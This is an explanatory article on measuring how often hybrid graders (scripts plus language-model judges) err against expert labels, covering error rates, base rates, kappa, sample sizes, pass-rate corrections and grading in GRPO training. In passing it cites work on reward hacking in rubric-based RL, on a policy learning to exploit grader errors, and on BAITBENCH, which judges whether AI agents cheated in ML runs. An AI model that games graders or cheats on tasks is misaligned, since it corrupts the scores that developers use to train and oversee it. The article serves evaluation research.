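# Measuring the error rates of hybrid graders against expert judgment

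## What a hybrid grader is and the two ways it can be wrong

AI developers have to grade many outputs, both to train a system and to compare it with others. Human experts are too slow and expensive to grade them all, so developers use software for most of the grading. For some tasks, a short program can compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. For other tasks no key exists, and developers ask a second language model whether the output meets a list of written requirements. Much professional work is *semi-verifiable*, meaning that a program can check some of the requirements but the rest need judgment. A *hybrid grader* grades such work with a programmatic *checker* and a language-model *judge*. A *verifier* is any automatic component that returns a verdict on an output, including a checker or a judge.

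Either part can err. Measuring how often requires comparing its verdicts with those of domain experts. An expert's verdict on an output is the output's *expert label*.

### A running example

Suppose a model receives a file of house sales and writes a short data-analysis report estimating how much a new tram line raised nearby prices. A script reads the estimate from the report and checks whether it is within 2% of a reference value. A judge then reads the whole report and decides whether it meets two *criteria*, or yes-or-no requirements: the method must suit the data, and the conclusion must follow from the results. The grader accepts the report only if the script and the judge both pass it.

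Tolerance checks like this are common in scientific work. *ReplicationBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. Those papers' authors supplied the tolerances, to allow for small numerical differences between equally correct analyses.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete hybrid grader for assistants that operate an Android phone. Its rules check the phone's state: whether the message went to the right person, whether the order or the alarm exists, and whether the assistant went ahead after the user said no. A judge with a weighted rubric scores what the rules cannot check, such as how well a lunch order fits the user's tastes. The final score is λ × (rule score) + (1 − λ) × (judge score). The weight λ is 1 for tasks that rules settle entirely and 0 for tasks of pure judgment. For tasks in between, the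 judge's score gets more weight when more of the requirements depend on the user's preferences. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional work, benchmark designers often combine the two methods. One of its examples, CRMArena-Pro, scores answers by exact match and uses a judge to assess the agent's awareness of confidentiality.

A weighted sum is a score, though, and an error is a wrong verdict. A score of 0.7 could come from flawless phone-state checks and a mediocre rubric result, or the other way round. Before they can count errors, evaluators have to set a pass mark or else count criterion by criterion. The same holds for rewards that come from rubrics alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a typical one: add up the weights of the criteria that the judge considers met, then divide by the total positive weight. (That paper speaks of "semi-verifiable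 rewards" where the judge replaces the deterministic checks; here a semi-verifiable task keeps them for whatever a program can check.)

### Two errors and the rates built on them

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the grader accepts. Suppose a tram report compares prices near the line before and after it opened, but doesn't account for the rise in prices across the whole city. A coding error happens to cancel this mistake, so the estimate falls within tolerance, and the judge accepts the tidy regression table without questioning it, though an expert would have rejected the report. A *false negative* is a right output that the grader rejects. This can happen when a report gives the correct estimate as 0.041 but the script is written to match 4.1%, or when a report uses a sound method that the judge doesn't recognise.

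Every output falls into one of four cells:

| | Expert: right | Expert: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Grader rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- *False-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts: FP / (FP + TN).
- *False-negative rate*, the share of right outputs that it rejects: FN / (FN + TP).
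- *Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- *Recall*, the share of right outputs that it accepts: TP / (TP + FN), which equals one minus the false-negative rate.
- *Youden's J*: one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) interpret J as a grader's net discriminating power. A grader is perfect if J is 1, no better than chance if J is 0, and systematically misleading if J is negative. A grader that accepts everything has a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, so its J is 0, the same as for a coin toss. J also weights the two errors equally. A grader that accepts 25% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones has a J of 0.70, and so does one that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 25% of right ones, although few people would consider the two interchangeable.

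Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, filled in such a table for the numerical half of the running example. They gave a data-analysis system 153 questions with single-number answers, and a human annotator marked 72 of the system's answers right and 81 wrong. A script with a 2% tolerance accepted 62 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, which gives a false-negative rate of 14%, a false-positive rate of zero and a J of 0.86. When they passed the script's rejections to a language model, the pair accepted 70 of the 72 and still none of the 81, for a J of 0.97. The comparison slightly favors the language model because the annotator applied the same 3% tolerance as the model did, so an answer that was off by 2.5% counted as right even though the script would reject it. There was also only one annotator, who could see the automatic grades while sorting the cases. The labels cover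 only the number, so they can't show how accurately a judge decides whether a method suits the data.

### The same rates at different base rates

The false-positive and false-negative rates each describe how the grader treats one kind of output, wrong or right. How likely an accepted output is to be right also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are right. For example, a grader that accepts 95% of right reports and 5% of wrong ones might mark 2,000 reports from a competent model and 2,000 from a weak one.

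| | Half the reports are right | One in twenty is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted (TP) | 950 | 95 |
| Right, rejected (FN) | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 950 | 1,805 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 95% | 50% |

The grader is the same in both columns. For the competent model, 19 in 20 accepted reports are right. For the weak model, only half are, because wrong reports are so numerous that 5% of them equals 95% of the few right ones. With base rate b, the precision is b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as precision minus the base rate, which is the improvement to expect from resampling until the verifier accepts something. The gain is 45 points in both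 columns, from 50% to 95% for the competent model and from 5% to 50% for the weak one.

Base rates also distort the pass rate that a benchmark reports. For the grader in the table, the reported pass rate is 5% plus 0.9 times the true share of right outputs. A system that is right 5% of the time would therefore score 9.5%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 90.5%, so a true gap of 90 points would appear as 81. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge overstates low accuracies and understates high ones, and shows that evaluators can correct for it once they have measured the judge's two error rates.

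### One name, several denominators

Published false-positive rates have different denominators, so anyone comparing them has to check which one each paper uses. Rad and colleagues divide false positives by the number of wrong outputs, as does *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study that searches verifiers for faults before training begins. Other papers divide by the number of accepted outputs, which makes the "false-positive rate" equal to one minus precision. This practice goes back at least to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the mathematics model Minerva, which defined a false positive as a correct final answer with incomplete or incorrect reasoning behind it. On average, about 8% of correct final answers were false positives. The estimate rose to 30% for problems where a single sample out of 256 had reached the correct answer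 and the majority vote had missed it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same definition and denominator in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports "false-positive and false-negative rates" for several judges against a panel of three stronger models. For each judge, the two rates and the agreement figure add up to 100%, so the rates must be shares of all the criteria judged. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive figure of 19.8% on science questions therefore understates how often it passes wrong outputs. If the panel had rejected half of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have passed about 40% of those rejected.

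False negatives have the same problem. *TinyV* (2025), a study of answer checking in mathematics, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That is a share of rejections, and calculating the false-negative rate would also require the number of correct responses that the checker accepted.

In the right-hand column of the table above, the 95 false positives are 5% of the wrong reports, 50% of the accepted reports and 4.75% of all reports. In the left-hand column, where the test set is balanced, the first two figures are both 5% for this grader, which may be why people still confuse the two definitions. Specialists confuse them too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that 15.3% of accepted programs, meaning those that passed a small set of tests, failed a much larger set. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the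 false-positive rate as a share of wrong outputs, and it restates Zhang's figure in words that read as a share of the wrong programs. It is safest to look for the four counts, from which a reader can compute any of these ratios.

What counts as "wrong" also depends on the standard. The tram report with the lucky coding slip is right if judged only against an answer key, but an expert who reads the method would judge it wrong, and by that standard the script's pass is a false positive.

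### How reinforcement learning uses a grader

A wrong verdict makes an evaluation score less accurate, but in reinforcement learning it changes the model itself. The model being trained is called the *policy*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for training it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same task, say eight reports on the tram line, and the grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the output's *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the output's score. GRPO then updates the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the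 group's average.

If the grader accepts three of the eight reports, with a score of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average score is 0.375. Each accepted report then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. These values don't depend on the expert's judgment, so if one of the three accepted reports is a false positive, the update reinforces it as strongly as the two sound ones. Likewise, the update discourages a false negative as strongly as the bad reports. When all eight reports receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that round. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the lasting harm from a wrong verdict depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to reproduce what caused it.

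### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Many papers summarize a grader with a single number, the share of outputs on which it agrees with the reference labels. That figure is 95% in both columns of the table above. For the weak model, a grader that rejected every report without reading it would also reach 95%.

The problem also arises when most outputs are good. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and compared their verdicts with expert labels for the feedback written by six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so failing to reject it barely lowered the judges' overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have a J of 0.21 and agree with the experts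 about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would agree 92.5% of the time.

The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. In Mahmoud and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The decline looks modest, but the mix of errors also changed, from about three false positives for every two false negatives on medical questions to nine for every two on science questions.

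A hybrid grader's errors can come from its script or its judge, and the fix depends on which. Suppose the grader of tram reports disagrees with the expert on ten reports in a hundred. If the script misread the estimate in ten sound reports, a programmer can probably fix it in an afternoon, but work on the script won't help if the judge accepted ten unsuitable methods. Zheng and Hsu's errors came from the script. An early version took the last number in the output as the answer, and it agreed with the annotator on only 65% of the questions. All 53 errors were false negatives, and a better procedure for locating the answer reduced them to 10.

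The final verdict can hide an error completely. When the script rejects a report, the grader rejects it whatever the judge thinks of the method, so the final verdict doesn't show whether the judge would have approved a hopeless method. To find such errors, evaluators have to record each part's verdict on every report and ask the expert about the estimate, the method and the conclusion separately.

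## Expert labels as the standard, and how many are needed

### What experts have to label

Experts need to label a tram report's estimate, method and conclusion separately, and also label whether they would accept the report as a whole. The estimate label is used to measure the script's errors, the method and conclusion labels to measure the judge's, and the overall label to measure errors in the grader's final verdict.

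Evaluators can't work out the overall label from the other three. An expert may reject a report because it prints the sellers' names, even if its estimate is correct, its method is suitable and its conclusion is sound. That rejection suggests the rubric is missing a criterion, which improving the script or the judge wouldn't add.

Experts also need to fill in every label, even when one label already decides the outcome. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI peer reviews. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had found it correct, which saved time and suited the study's question. In a study of graders, the same shortcut would leave the method unlabeled in every report with a wrong estimate, and those are the reports where the script's rejection hides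 the judge's errors.

The instructions must also make clear which question the expert is answering. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collect two labels for each run of a web-browsing agent, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall gets full credit for its work but fails on the outcome. With a single "success" label, annotators would disagree on whether that run passed.

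Expert labels take a long time to produce. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional reports in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. In that time they wrote the task and 15 to 60 criteria, then marked three reports yes or no on each criterion with a short justification. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. It divides each replication into requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes each, but grading by hand still took tens of hours per paper.

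### Blind labels and informed labels

An expert who has seen the grader's verdict may lean toward it, so experts should label first. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the validation sample has three items from each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged whether each response met each criterion. They did not see one another's judgments or the grader's. The evaluators then compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two. Where those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided (adjudication).

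Rosset and colleagues measured how annotators' judgments change when they do see the verdict. For their dataset, CUAVerifierBench, outside annotators judged 106 browser runs. They first saw only the task, the unscored rubric and the run. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. Between the two stages, the verifier's agreement with the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its false-negative rate fell from 62% to 35%. Both changes came from the annotators, who reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure.

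Rosset and colleagues attribute the reversals to failures that the verifier found and the annotators had missed. That is plausible, because annotators can miss a decisive screenshot in a long run, but some may have deferred to the verifier, and these figures don't show which reversals happened for which reason. A new expert could settle the reversed cases without knowing which label came first. Until then, it is safer to base error rates on the blind labels and use the informed labels to find mistakes in them.

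A grader can also influence the labels in a less obvious way, by limiting what the annotator sees. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested a judge that decides whether a recommended film, toy or business exists in a catalog. In an early round, the annotator chose among candidate entries supplied by the matching program under test. Entries that the program had missed never appeared on the form, so its measured recall on one catalog was exactly 100%, and Ravikumar discarded the labels. The tram script's extraction errors would be hidden in the same way if the expert saw only the estimate it had extracted.

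Ravikumar's later form also showed the judge's verdict. A second round hid the verdict for 59 items, and 94.9% of the labels matched the earlier ones. But the candidate lists had also changed, and a sample that small had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so the test was inconclusive.

### Cohen's kappa and skewed classes

Two experts who labeled at random would still agree on some outputs. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share:

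κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each expert kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the table, two experts label 100 tram reports from a middling model and 100 from a good one.

| | Middling model | Good model |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
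| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For the middling model, each expert accepts half the reports, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. For the good model, each accepts 90%, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The lower kappa reflects the fact that when one expert rejects one of the good model's reports, the other agrees only half the time, but it doesn't mean that the experts became less careful.

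The same effect distorts comparisons between graders. The grader in the previous section, with both error rates at 5%, has a kappa of 0.90 when half the reports are right and 0.63 when one in twenty is. Two published kappas are therefore comparable only if their base rates are similar.

Many rubric benchmarks report macro-F1 instead. For one class, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), counting that class as positive. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a judge that approves everything can't score above 0.5. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses it because plain accuracy misleads when most criteria fall in one class. It is also symmetric, which suits a comparison of two physicians when neither is the reference. But it still changes with the base rate. For the two experts in the table, it is 0.90 on the middling model's reports and 0.72 on the good model's.

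### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how accurate a grader can appear. Suppose each expert errs independently on 10% of outputs. Two experts then agree on 82% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a perfect grader would agree with either of them on only 90%. A grader that agrees with an expert on 82% of outputs is about as accurate as another expert, if its errors are also independent. A grader that makes fewer errors than a single expert can therefore agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other.

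Physicians disagree often enough to limit how closely a grader can match their judgments. HealthBench is a benchmark of health conversations that uses physicians' criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed its 60,896 physician judgments, which cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. HealthBench reports that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that model graders agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709.

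Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in labels and the criterion 15.8%, while neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Completing the task description before hiring more experts may therefore be worthwhile, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted for only about 3% of the variance.

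Experts agreed much more closely on ProfBench's professional reports than on HealthBench. When two more experts repeated 1,127 of ProfBench's labels, Wang and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.912. The criteria may explain much of the difference. A typical ProfBench criterion is whether an investment memo states that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a fund's credit rating, while most of HealthBench's criteria require a value judgment.

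Judges fall well short of ProfBench's experts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared four models' labels with the experts' on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. With the team's own prompt, GPT-5 mini did best, reaching a kappa of 0.58. Disagreement among experts can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from the judge. The team, who were not experts, also relabeled 367 criteria. Their kappa against the experts was only 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the judge on the same criteria. Non-experts' labels would therefore have been a worse standard than the judge's own.

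For research code, *PaperBench* compared judges with human grades on replications of five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper, while the larger o1 had an F1 of 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

Whether a grader matches human agreement depends on which labels serve as the reference. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro-F1 of 0.756. The adjudicated labels agreed with one physician at 0.858 and with the other at 0.898, as expected, since they derive partly from those physicians' labels. The benchmark uses the physician-to-physician figure as its reference line, so a grader that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would exceed that line but still do worse than either physician against the same labels. The clinical-reasoning benchmark avoids giving physicians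 this advantage by leaving each physician's own labels out of the reference used to score that physician.

Rosset and colleagues' claim of parity with humans also depends on the choice of labels. They compare a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and annotators with kappas of 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. The kappa of 0.39 from the blind stage is well below that range.

### Errors in the standard

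An answer key can be wrong even when a leading specialist wrote it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the physicists who contributed them. It asks for numerical answers so that grading doesn't need a judge. The team at first marked several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong because the original solutions contained subtle errors, which they found when they went back to the contributors. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. Two of the problems had also left a convention unspecified, so the key now allows for the conventions that the agents chose.

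Errors in the answer key matter more as the model gets better. If the key is wrong on four problems in a hundred and the model is wrong on two others, a perfect comparison script marks six answers wrong, even though four of them are right.

Label errors also distort measured error rates more when one class is rare. The weak model from the previous section produced 100 right reports and 1,900 wrong ones. An expert who mislabels 2% of each would label 98 of the right reports and 38 of the wrong ones as right. A perfect grader would reject those 38, so its measured false-negative rate would be 38 out of 136, or 28%, while its measured false-positive rate would be about 0.1%. A second expert should therefore recheck every label in the rare class before disagreements are counted as grader errors.

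Chandra and colleagues rechecked only the model's apparent errors. Rechecking only the disagreements between grader and expert misses cases where both made the same mistake. That risk is small for a ten-digit number but much larger for a criterion such as "the method suits the data", because a fluent report can mislead both an expert and a judge. A random sample of the agreements also needs rechecking.

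Some disputes over labels arise from how the criteria are defined. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labeled successful, and rejected eight. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks from their experiments on rubric quality because they found vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. Relabeling won't fix a criterion that careful experts can reasonably interpret in different ways.

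### What a panel of models can replace

Because experts are scarce, some evaluators use a panel of strong models as the reference, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with three models. Taking a majority vote reduces the error rate if the models err independently. Three judges that each err on 10% of outputs would then be wrong as a panel on 2.8%. If they always err on the same outputs, the panel is wrong on 10%, the same as a single judge.

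Models tend to notice the same things. In Kim and colleagues' study, criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human. But the AI reviewers shared weaknesses, including a limited grasp of the methods accepted in a particular subfield. The study measured which problems reviewers raise, so the overlap doesn't translate directly into shared errors on yes-or-no criteria, but it does make independent errors a poor default assumption.

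Agreement among models does not show that they are accurate. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used two models to judge whether AI agents had cheated in 1,258 machine-learning runs. The two agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, and a third model agreed with each of them about as often. But in a small human audit that concentrated on difficult runs, the first two models' shared verdict matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases.

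A panel is still useful once experts have measured its error rates on the same kind of output. It can then grade thousands of outputs that no expert will read, or help identify doubtful labels, as GPT-6 Astra's answers did in physics. It can't provide the first measurement of error rates, because a judge and a panel may agree when both are wrong.

### How many labels one error rate needs

The relevant sample size for a false-positive rate is the number of wrong outputs, and for a false-negative rate it is the number of right ones. For x errors among n such outputs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is:

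(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Zheng and Hsu's script rejected 10 of 72 right answers, so the interval for its false-negative rate is 8% to 24%. It accepted none of the 81 wrong answers, so the interval for its false-positive rate is 0% to 4.5%. For the false-positive rate, the simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give an interval of 0% to 0%, implying certainty that the rate is exactly zero.

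When there are no errors at all, a shortcut known as the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives among n wrong outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No false positives among 100 wrong reports is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 3%. (The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because it leaves 2.5% in the upper tail and not 5%.)

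To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1%, evaluators need about 300 wrong outputs with no false positives among them. If one report in ten is wrong, they would have to label about 3,000 randomly drawn reports to find that many. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 outputs of the relevant kind, and estimating it to within three points takes about 385.

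These formulas assume that outputs are independent, but outputs for the same task often fail for the same reason. If a judge misapplies the method criterion to one city's data, it may accept every flawed report on that city. The effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between the grader's errors on outputs for the same task. For 100 wrong reports spread over ten tasks, with ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 / 3.7, or about 27. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 11%.

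It is therefore better to label a few outputs from each of many tasks than many outputs from a few tasks. Counted by task, *PaperBench*'s judge figures rest on five papers, however many requirements each contains. To estimate uncertainty, evaluators can use a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks and recomputes the error rate each time. Prasad and colleagues did this with their generated datasets, keeping all the runs on a dataset together. If the grader made no errors in the sample, every resample will also contain none, so evaluators have to rely on the effective sample size instead.

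### Samples picked for disagreement

Evaluators with little expert time often use it on outputs where two judges disagree. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't show how common they are. Suppose two judges grade 1,000 outputs and agree on 940, of which they get 20 wrong. They disagree on the other 60, and each is right on 30 of those. Each judge is then right on 950 outputs, or 95%. Auditing only the disagreements would put each judge's accuracy at 50%, and auditing only the agreements would put it at 98%.

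The human audit in *BAITBENCH* had 31 blind labels, concentrated on difficult runs, especially those where the two judges disagreed. With unclear cases excluded, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25 runs. Prasad and colleagues say this is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

A sample that overrepresents some groups can still yield an unbiased rate if evaluators draw at random within each group and weight each group by its true size. Ravikumar drew more heavily on titles that the judge had placed outside the catalog. In the labeled sample, 64% of titles were in the catalog. After reweighting to match the 1,200 recommendations the sample came from, 79% were. For a hybrid grader, the natural groups are the four combinations of script verdict and judge verdict.

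### Correcting a pass rate

The classic correction for a biased pass rate comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If b is the true share of right outputs, the grader's pass rate p is:

p = b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

Solving for b, and noting that recall minus the false-positive rate is Youden's J, gives:

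b = (p − false-positive rate) / J

Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity". Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 50% of reports. Its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.70, so the corrected share of right reports is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 43%. As a check, if 430 of 1,000 reports were right, the grader would pass 387 of them and 114 of the 570 wrong ones, or about 500 in total.

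The correction fixes the average pass rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. Ravikumar's judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on 201 titles, so its pass rate was only four points too low even though 12% of its verdicts were wrong. An evaluator comparing models could tolerate these errors, but a policy in training would still receive the wrong verdicts.

Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the inputs. If J is 0.10, a three-point error in the pass rate moves the result by 30 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for two judges on exam questions. When Mistral Large graded the biology answers of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, where the formula is undefined.

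Scarce labels can produce impossible results even when the judge is good. Ravikumar corrected the share of invented film titles for four recommenders, and three of the corrected shares were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labeled titles from outside the catalog. The labels from inside the catalog were also too few, because one different verdict would have changed all four results. The judge wrongly rejected one of 40 real films, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and three of the recommenders had observed rates below that.

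*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the expert labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. In its tuned version, PPI++, the estimate is:

expert pass rate on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabeled outputs − judge's pass rate on the labeled sample)

Suppose experts pass 44% of a random labeled sample, while the judge passes 51% of that sample and 50% of the remaining outputs. The labeled sample seems to have been slightly better than the rest, so the estimate is lowered by the one-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. With λ = 0.57, it drops to 43.4%. Evaluators choose λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. For a poor judge, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert labels. The original version of prediction-powered inference (PPI) fixes λ at 1.

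In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method and prove that PPI's variance is always smaller than Rogan-Gladen's in large samples. The table applies their formulas to a true pass rate of 43%, with 200 randomly chosen outputs that experts have labeled and 1,000 more that only the judge has graded. The second column uses a judge with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

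| 95% margin, in percentage points | J = 0.70 | J = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.4 | ±75 |
| PPI | ±6.2 | ±9.7 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 | ±6.8 |

Even with the better judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wider margin of error than using the expert labels alone. Relative to that same baseline, PPI++ narrows the margin by 1.6 points with the better judge and does not widen it with the poor one.

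Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI++, which is that it needs only the grader's two error rates, not labels on a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it therefore stays unbiased when the labeled sample has a different share of wrong outputs from the set under evaluation, as long as the error rates are the same in both. Evaluators can then seek out extra wrong outputs to label, or reuse one set of labels for several models.

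Reusing expert labels from one model's outputs to correct another model's scores is risky because a judge's error rates often differ between models. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison of the two models, correcting both models' scores with the same labels gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Evaluators who want to compare two models should therefore collect expert labels on outputs from both.

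## Measuring the checker

The script in the tram example checks a report in three steps. It finds the estimate in the text (extraction), converts it to a standard form so that "4.1%" and "4.10%" count as the same answer (normalization), and tests whether the result is within 2% of the reference value (comparison). Errors can enter at each step, and the reference value may also be wrong. For programming tasks, a checker usually runs the submitted program against a set of tests instead.

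### Where errors enter

Zheng and Hsu's early script took the wrong number from many correct outputs, so its extraction errors were all false negatives. Extraction can also cause false positives. Suppose the reference value for the tram's effect on prices is 4.1%, and a report concludes that prices rose 4.1% across the city but only 1.2% because of the tram. A script that looks for the reference value anywhere in the text would wrongly accept this report. Some graders use a language model for extraction. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a model extracts each value and its unit, and ordinary code does the comparison. A model can handle more ways of writing a number, but using one exposes the checker to the kinds of errors a judge makes.

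Normalization fails when it leaves two forms of the same answer looking different. The grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) converts units with a fixed table before comparing values. If a unit is missing from such a table, a correct answer in that unit can be marked wrong, which is a false negative. Data types cause similar problems. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for data-engineering agents, had to standardize comparisons between "true" and 1 and between different ways of recording a missing value.

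For numerical answers, the main choice in the comparison step is the tolerance. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of single-cell gene-expression analysis, lets task writers set an absolute or relative tolerance, a one-sided limit, or different margins above and below the reference. A relative tolerance allows a wider margin as the reference value grows. At 2%, a script accepts a whole number that is off by one once the reference reaches 50. For a reference of 800 house sales, it accepts anything from 784 to 816. The same tolerance is very strict near zero. If the tram had raised prices by 0.1%, the script would accept only estimates between 0.098% and 0.102%.

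### Wrong reference answers

If the reference value is wrong, the checker rejects right estimates and accepts wrong ones that contain the same mistake. A common safeguard is to run the reference solution through the checker and confirm that it passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, points out that this proves little when the reference solution also produced the reference answers, because the test then compares the solution with itself. One error in that study was found only when three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never mentioned. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the reference wrong. In another case, four candidates were all wrong even though they agreed on a figure that contradicted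 the reference.

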